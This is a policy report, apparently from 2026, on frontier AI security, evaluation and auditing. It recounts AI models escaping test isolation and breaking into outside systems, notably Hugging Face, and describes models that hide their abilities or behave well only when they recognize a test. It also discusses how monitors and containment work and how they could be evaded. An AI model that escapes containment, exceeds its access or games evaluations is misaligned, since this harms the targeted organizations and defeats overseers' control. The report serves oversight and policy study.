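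OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the intrusions in six of them, according to TechSpot. That rate doesn't show how often Claude would attack a real system if it could, because the tests were supposed to run without internet access. The models' instructions said they had none, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security." By September it had disclosed a fourth case. It also gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

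The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorized actions. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

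These cases had different causes, and no single rule would have prevented them all. OpenAI's models defeated the controls meant to isolate them, so stronger isolation might have contained them. Anthropic's problem was a connection left open by mistake, which a check before each test could have caught. The British testers wanted their model online, so instead of isolation they needed a way to notice unauthorized actions and stop them quickly.

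The breaches are also relevant to the older question of theft. OpenAI's models got into parts of the company's own research infrastructure before they reached anyone else's. This shows that OpenAI's internal barriers could fail against a capable attacker, which no published framework had revealed. But the models started on the inside, as a dishonest employee would, so the breaches don't show that an outside thief could have done the same.

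### OpenAI's new safeguards

OpenAI described its revised system on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now goes through three stages and must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it doesn't think current methods of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) are reliable enough on their own. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they produce, and has its strongest models continually try to break out. The job halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

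Staff can also order a halt, and a central control system must then stop the model's output within 35 seconds. The system works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on researchers writing a stop function into their own programs. The output also stops if the control system fails.

An incident on September 20 shows why OpenAI wanted this. An agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The 35 seconds count from the order to stop, so they would not have shortened any time staff spent deciding whether to give it. The automatic halt avoids that delay, but only for the kinds of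 behavior the monitors can detect.

Containment ends at the second stage, when OpenAI's employees start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies much more on the model's good behavior and on monitoring. At the third stage, after public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. It has outsiders test its most capable models before release. A law that dealt only with theft or only with training would not cover the second stage, when an unreleased model has access to the company's own systems.

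### A published promise and a set standard

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties," according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law lets each company decide how strong the protection should be. Companies may also redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

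Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a company must base its protections on a "Security Goal," which names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the resulting requirements include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, sandboxes to reduce the risk that models copy themselves out, and regular security reviews by independent outsiders. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

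Suppose one company promises in its framework that two people must approve any copying of the weights, and another promises "appropriate access controls." If an employee copies the weights without anyone's approval, the first company has clearly broken its promise, but the second can argue that its controls were appropriate. So a regulator that can enforce only what companies have written has the most power over those that make the most precise promises, and lawyers will advise their clients to be vague.

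Under the European approach, both companies would have to name the attackers they mean to withstand, such as criminal groups and dishonest employees. A reviewer could then hire specialists to imitate those attackers, and a successful theft would be evidence of a breach whatever the framework said. The code's main weakness is that a company could still choose attackers who are easy to stop. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum, such as RAND's level 3 for any model that would seriously help criminals attack computer systems.

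Naming an attacker isn't enough, though. No test can prove that a company would withstand a state, so officials would also need specific requirements they can check. A later RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries identified four things such a system needs: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. California's law is weakest on requirements. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues for giving federal agencies the power to set standards and hold companies to them. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, which in the version it described would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections. A court could apply that standard even to a company that had promised very little.

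The incidents of 2026 also exposed a gap in the law's coverage of smaller break-ins. No weights are reported to have left OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach, so a clause about the transfer of weights would not have applied. The clause on internal use concerns catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for disasters such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale at Hugging Face. To prevent smaller break-ins, a legislature would need to require containment directly. It could instead make the developer pay for the damage, but that is a matter of liability.

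OpenAI now supports binding requirements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Its October proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to require security from developers, services that host models, and organizations that build products on them.

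### What strict security would cost

OpenAI's extra 20% is the clearest figure anyone has given for the burden of containment, and a company of its size can absorb it. The effect on outside researchers is harder to measure. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relayed reports from researchers who had lost their access to OpenAI's cybersecurity program. If those reports are right, OpenAI shut out some of the people best placed to find problems just when it was most worried about security.

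A security rule can restrict access to a model's weights and still allow outside scrutiny. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require being able to read all its weights. An auditor can run experiments and study the model's activations on the developer's own servers, without being able to take a copy of the model. This is slower and leaves the auditor dependent on the company's equipment, but it would preserve much of the deep access that helped the investigators in Anthropic's blind tests.

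No such compromise is possible for open models, because anyone who can download the weights can copy them. Requiring level 3 for every capable model would effectively ban publishing one. A ban would also hurt security, because defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for models like Astra, which could greatly help attackers, and weak for models whose abilities are already widely available.

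Strict security rules would burden small firms most, because a secure data center costs about the same however many customers a company has. SB 53 spares them by applying its framework requirement only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to BillTrack50. But revenue is a poor guide to what a thief could do with a model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) itself warns that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. A thief will target whichever company guards a dangerous model least well, so the duty to protect weights should depend on what the model can do. A small firm that can't afford the protection could rent space in a data center that already has it.

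## What can tests of a model tell a regulator?

If security duties depend on what a model can do, someone has to find that out, usually by running an evaluation. Evaluations are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Breaking into a well-defended test server proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a different prompt.

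### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, so testers give the model good tools and often reduce its safeguards, which makes the test itself risky. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their cyber abilities, as the company explained in its October proposal.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it toward harm. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays past sessions with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how a new model behaves before staff can use it for ordinary work. Other tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. The company also evaluates how easy a model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat does better on this measure than one that cheats without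 writing anything.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model withstand attacks. These protections include classifiers, which are smaller programs that try to detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI tests its protections with automated attacks before it releases a model.

A regulator needs to know which kind of evaluation produced a result. A model that refuses every request to write an attack program has done well on a test of its safeguards, but someone who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing. Another model might have alarming abilities but never use them unless asked.

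### How OpenAI tested Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks largely by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, sets requirements for two levels of capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

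The definition of Critical concerns a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance when it has the right tools and access. A failure with poor tools would therefore not have shown that the model fell short of Critical.

OpenAI first judged that Astra might meet the threshold, and it acted on that possibility. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. From August 7 it also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. The monitoring uses classifiers that read the model's activations at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*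 (2026). After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the threshold. It chose to strengthen the safeguards and continue preparing the model for release.

So the tests led OpenAI to act before it was sure of the answer. But that summer, OpenAI wasn't monitoring another model, the one that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. When safeguards depend on an estimate of capability, an estimate that is too low leaves them off. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that escaped was about the size of Sol, so the new rule would probably have covered it.

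### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester puts a model through n trials and sees no failures. If each trial has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

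p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still be failing once in every 1,000 conversations, which would mean a million failures in a billion conversations. The true number could be far lower, even zero. To rule out a failure rate higher than one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion clean trials.

A test could easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic reviewed its own records and found intrusions into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, a tester who ran 3,000 would have had an 88% chance of seeing no intrusion.

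The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is rarely true. Testers often write many versions of the same few scenarios. If a tester produces 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 situations, and the model's behavior depends mainly on the situation, the test amounts to roughly 30 trials. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

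Real users also do things that testers didn't think of, and attackers choose prompts they expect to work and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails at random once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so others can then reuse a prompt that worked. An AI agent may also work for hours with access to email, files and the internet, which gives it many more chances to go wrong than it has in a short test conversation.

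Testers can do better than sampling at random by searching for the conditions in which a model is most likely to fail. A failure found this way is useful evidence, but the failure rate in these tests doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Measuring that requires monitoring the model while people use it. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during internal use and checks whether the underlying model's behavior has changed. Monitoring provides far more trials than any test, but some of the people in those trials are already exposed to the risk.

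The failure rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A million rude replies would be embarrassing, but one successful attack on a hospital network could kill people. A regulator therefore has to ask for more trials when the possible harm is greater, and for the worst harms no practical number is enough.

### Four ways a result can mislead

A capability score depends on the tester as well as the model. Testers who use better prompts, add tools or let the model work longer may find abilities that others missed. A developer that wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into the test. The model may also hide its abilities, and in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, investigators could not reliably identify models trained to do so. Europe's code of practice addresses part of this problem by requiring testers to work at least as hard at drawing out a model's abilities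 as a realistic attacker would.

Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of models that recognize tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its ability to recognize them, and then it misbehaved in roughly 8%. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could produce a million clean trials, and the 3/n bound would describe only its behavior in tests. Replaying real work, as OpenAI does with its Codex records, should make a test harder to spot. But old sessions can't show what a model would do with tools or permissions that earlier models never had.

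Benchmarks also become less useful once several models answer nearly every question correctly, because their scores no longer show which is more capable or by how much. Risk categories can have the same problem. Astra has reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a much more dangerous successor would get the same rating. Regulators who write a benchmark into law would need to keep paying for harder ones.

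A test before release may come too late or never happen. OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so a law requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it. The risk assessment in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar gap. It covers models used outside the company but, according to OpenAI, includes internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Developers would have to test during training, and again before giving staff access, to catch dangerous models before they can act on the company's own systems.

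### Making the developer argue that a model is safe

Under an ordinary testing rule, officials have to find a reason to worry, and if they run out of time, the model goes on sale. A safety case instead puts the burden on the developer, who must fill any gap in the evidence before going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports.

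*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to build a safety case for advanced AI. The developer first specifies the outcomes it must prevent, then breaks the system into parts and argues that each is unlikely to cause those outcomes. It must also consider how the parts could fail together. A flow chart connects each claim to the reasons for it, and the developer can attach probabilities to the claims and combine them into an overall estimate of risk.

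The paper groups the possible arguments into four types: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest for a regulator to check, and capability evaluations can support it. The developer of a model like Astra can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks, so it has to rely on controls and the model's good behavior, which need the other kinds of evaluation.

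Suppose a company wants to let its staff use such a model with internet access, and must argue that the model won't break into outside systems. The company runs 30,000 realistic tasks and sees no attempted break-in, so it estimates that the model attempts one in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. It then stages 300 break-ins, and its monitors catch all of them, so it estimates that they miss fewer than one in 100 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one undetected attempt per million tasks.

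That figure depends on the assumption that attempts and missed detections are unrelated. If the model attempts a break-in mainly when it expects the monitors to miss it, the true rate could be close to one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If the model also recognized the 30,000 tasks as tests, even that estimate is unreliable. A good reviewer would check these assumptions first, and the main practical benefit of a safety case is that the developer has to write them down.

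But the developer still chooses the argument. It may leave out a danger it hasn't thought of or pick the evidence that suits it, and a reviewer needs considerable expertise to notice what is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines AI safety cases in light of practice in other industries, describes an argument that should run from development until after deployment, so a report written just before release would miss most of it.

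In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI would be harder to analyze as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability. The company was still working toward them. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's system of safety reviews, which assess both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to its next stage. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model. That puts some of the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. But OpenAI gathers the evidence, sets the standard and judges whether it has been met. Its internal Safety Advisory Group checks some of these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A government could ask for the same evidence and appoint its own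 reviewers to judge it.

### Who tests, and by what right

After Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered something close to a mandatory safety case. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." President Trump signed a much weaker order on June 2.

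*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that the operators of important systems can strengthen their defenses early. The section of the order that sets out this process cannot be used to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

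The process therefore measures one kind of capability, and doesn't require anyone to test how the model tends to behave or whether its safeguards work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has a somewhat wider remit. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that these tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

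Participation is voluntary, but companies may feel they can't refuse. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but points out that it creates a permanent review process. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The White House finalized the testing framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute that has done much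 of the public testing could lose access to American models.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks that could spread widely, to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. The Act does not require outside evaluators, so developers can do this work themselves. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to bring in qualified outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

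American states have wavered on requiring outside testing. California's legislators added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. New York's RAISE Act originally included one, but it was removed after fierce opposition. Both laws now make outside review optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois kept its requirement for outside review.

Some outside researchers now work inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four private research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they independently evaluate how well its models are aligned, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure space on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors can see things that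 a government tester with 30 days of access might not, but their access depends on OpenAI's permission.

| Who tests | Basis for access | What they examine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under the June order | Developer's consent | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| CAISI | Agreements with five companies | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Before public release |
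| Developers and outside evaluators in the EU | Legal duty, with further promises in the code | A broad range of risks, including large-scale manipulation | Before and after release |
| Private assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI's invitation | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Pilot from November 2026 |

Europe has the strongest legal claim to test results, while the American agencies have classified knowledge of cyberattacks that few outside evaluators could match. A regulator with both would be better equipped than one with either alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would be a partial step toward that combination. The bill would require developers to publish risk assessments when they release a frontier model, but its government testing program would also be voluntary.

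### Should a result trigger a fixed consequence?

If the law doesn't require any action after a bad test result, the decision stays with developers who may have spent a year and a great deal of money on the model. They can always find a reason why the result doesn't matter. They have less room to dismiss it if the law says in advance what must follow, such as stronger security, monitoring or a delay, and their competitors face the same rule. In its September policy plan, OpenAI itself calls for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities.

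Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. American state laws mostly cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a well-designed model just below that line may be more dangerous than a poorly designed one above it. Capability thresholds are more directly related to danger, but two models that score 49 and 51 on a test may be equally dangerous, and only one of them crosses a limit of 50. Developers would also have a reason to test less rigorously, since a low score would save them money.

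These are good objections to a single threshold with a ban above it, but they have less force against consequences that increase gradually, beginning with closer monitoring and further tests. A law could also apply a consequence whenever the developer can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it slowed training because Astra might be at the Critical level. Under such a rule, a weak test wouldn't help the developer, because it would leave the doubt in place. The amount of computation would still be useful for deciding which models need testing, since officials can know it before any test is run.

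Who controls the threshold matters more than exactly where it is set. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, in the same month that Astra approached the framework's top level. OpenAI said the document no longer suited the systems it was building, which is plausible. But a company can't be bound by limits that it can rewrite when its models reach them. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The draft Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI's director advise each year, starting by 2028, on whether key legal definitions need updating.

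Under the June order, the NSA's director already sets the threshold, rather than the companies. Because the process is classified, developers can't easily train their models to beat it, but outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith." The government could publicly describe the abilities that make a model "covered," and what follows from that status, while keeping the test problems secret.

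## Who should audit AI companies, and what should they check?

Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous, but the public usually hears about them from the company that wants to sell the model. An auditor checks whether that company ran its tests properly, reported them honestly and acted on the results. Experience in another industry suggests that auditors are far more truthful when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them. But in the United States, the first state law to require such audits, the main federal proposal and a White House accord all let the company choose its auditor.

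### What an audit would cover

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information." An auditor can verify that a company ran a test by reading the logs and rerunning part of it, but also needs a standard to judge whether the test was good enough.

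Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits. But the paper acknowledges that the cheaper kinds of audit can find little.

The paper recommends that audits cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes using a model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Unintended behavior causes serious harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files. Information security covers theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of the models. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

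Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog. Every entry fit a category except those that didn't involve general-purpose AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. The researchers left out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, because an auditor can't easily trace these to one company's decisions.

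The frontier laws of California and New York omit the social category, which comes closest to Klein's concern about human-seeming products. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could approve a company without asking whether its chatbot harms lonely users.

An accurate audit of one model can also give the wrong impression of the company, because developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

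An audit finding can go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same, for example if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe product. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may still carry out the steps when a larger program splits the work into separate tasks. A company may also protect its public interface well but leave the servers that hold its weights exposed.

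Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Auditors could find evidence in hardware records of a large training run that the company hadn't disclosed, or learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a safety check that the company's written policy requires.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of a clean audit depends on how thorough the auditor was. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's claims.

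| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
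| 2. Moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model, process and decision; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
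| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Only level 1 was in use when the paper appeared. The paper lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the earliest examples. A typical conclusion at this level would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, reads records of its decisions, and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. This can expose careless work and selective reporting, but a company that tried to deceive its auditor would probably succeed at either level.

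Levels 3 and 4 address that possibility. They are much harder to reach because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, and leave little trace. A level 4 audit would include paying bounties to whistleblowers and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this degree of certainty to verify an agreement on AI safety. The researchers' dates for reaching both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

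For now, they recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. OpenAI's pilot with embedded outside researchers has some features of level 2, but a level 2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions.

The main obstacles to auditing AI companies are likely to be limited expertise, secrecy, and the lack of firm standards to audit against. Cost is probably a smaller problem, since even a $5 million audit would be only about 6% of GPT-4's reported training bill.

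### Illinois's audit requirement

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but Brundage and colleagues point out that AI regulations contain few substantive standards. Companies generally must have some safety and security policies, but in many places nobody has specified what those policies must achieve. Auditors also lack generally accepted criteria for how much evidence to demand. If a company promises only to test its models when it sees fit, an auditor can confirm that it kept the promise, but the public learns almost nothing from that.

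Illinois's new audit requirement has this weakness. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. These companies must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

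The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids an auditor and the company it audits from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

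The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The report must also list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest, and the methods used. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Requiring a signature may improve the audit, since Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations.

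But the audit covers compliance with a section of the law that, like California's SB 53, mostly requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law doesn't specify how low the risks must be. An auditor can report that a company violated its framework, but has no legal standard for objecting that the framework was too weak.

The attorney general may also have to decide whether to sue a company without seeing the most important passage of its audit report. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, but the audit provisions entitle that office only to a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets or security, and must justify them as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

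### Licensed auditors and a voluntary deadline

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a broader role for auditors. CAISI would license private auditors, known as independent verification organizations, to check whether a developer complies with the act and whether its framework achieves an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk. An auditor could then object to an inadequate framework even if the developer followed it, though much would depend on how officials interpreted "acceptable."

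CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Developers would need an audit within a year of the act's passage and another every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. CAISI's director could order more audits, for example after a critical safety incident. An auditor might have to file a supplementary report if new information undermined its earlier finding that a company was managing its risks. Virginia's legislature considered a similar licensing system this year but opted for a study instead.

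The draft would make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Some protection is reasonable because auditors are usually far smaller than the companies they examine, and fear of an enormous judgment could drive them away from the riskiest models, which most need outside scrutiny. But Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. The sponsors' summary lists no such condition, so the main risk for a careless auditor might be losing its license.

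The White House has acted sooner, but its accord with AI companies is voluntary. President Trump signed it in September 2026 with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The auditor's task is "to monitor model safety," according to a White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

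The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses the December 31 deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor may start work a month before those standards exist.

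| | Illinois law | Great American AI Act draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company, from a list of license holders | The company |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | "Model safety" |
| Timing | Every year from 2028 | Within a year of passage, then every six months | Hiring by December 31, 2026; no date for results |
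| If a company refuses | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible referral to the US attorney general or participating states | No penalty |

Some AI companies now want the law to require independent audits. OpenAI said in September that it supported the audit requirement in another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never backed this kind of federal mandate before.

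### How auditors behaved in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 plants, selected at random, under different rules for two years.

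Plants under the old rules chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which was modest compared with the differences between plants, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

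Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements each contributed, because the plants got all three together.

### How New York City's employers responded

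An audit requirement can also fail before an auditor does any work. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

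Many of the other employers may not have broken the law. The rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer ignored the law or wasn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

The audits that employers did publish looked remarkably good. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

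impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

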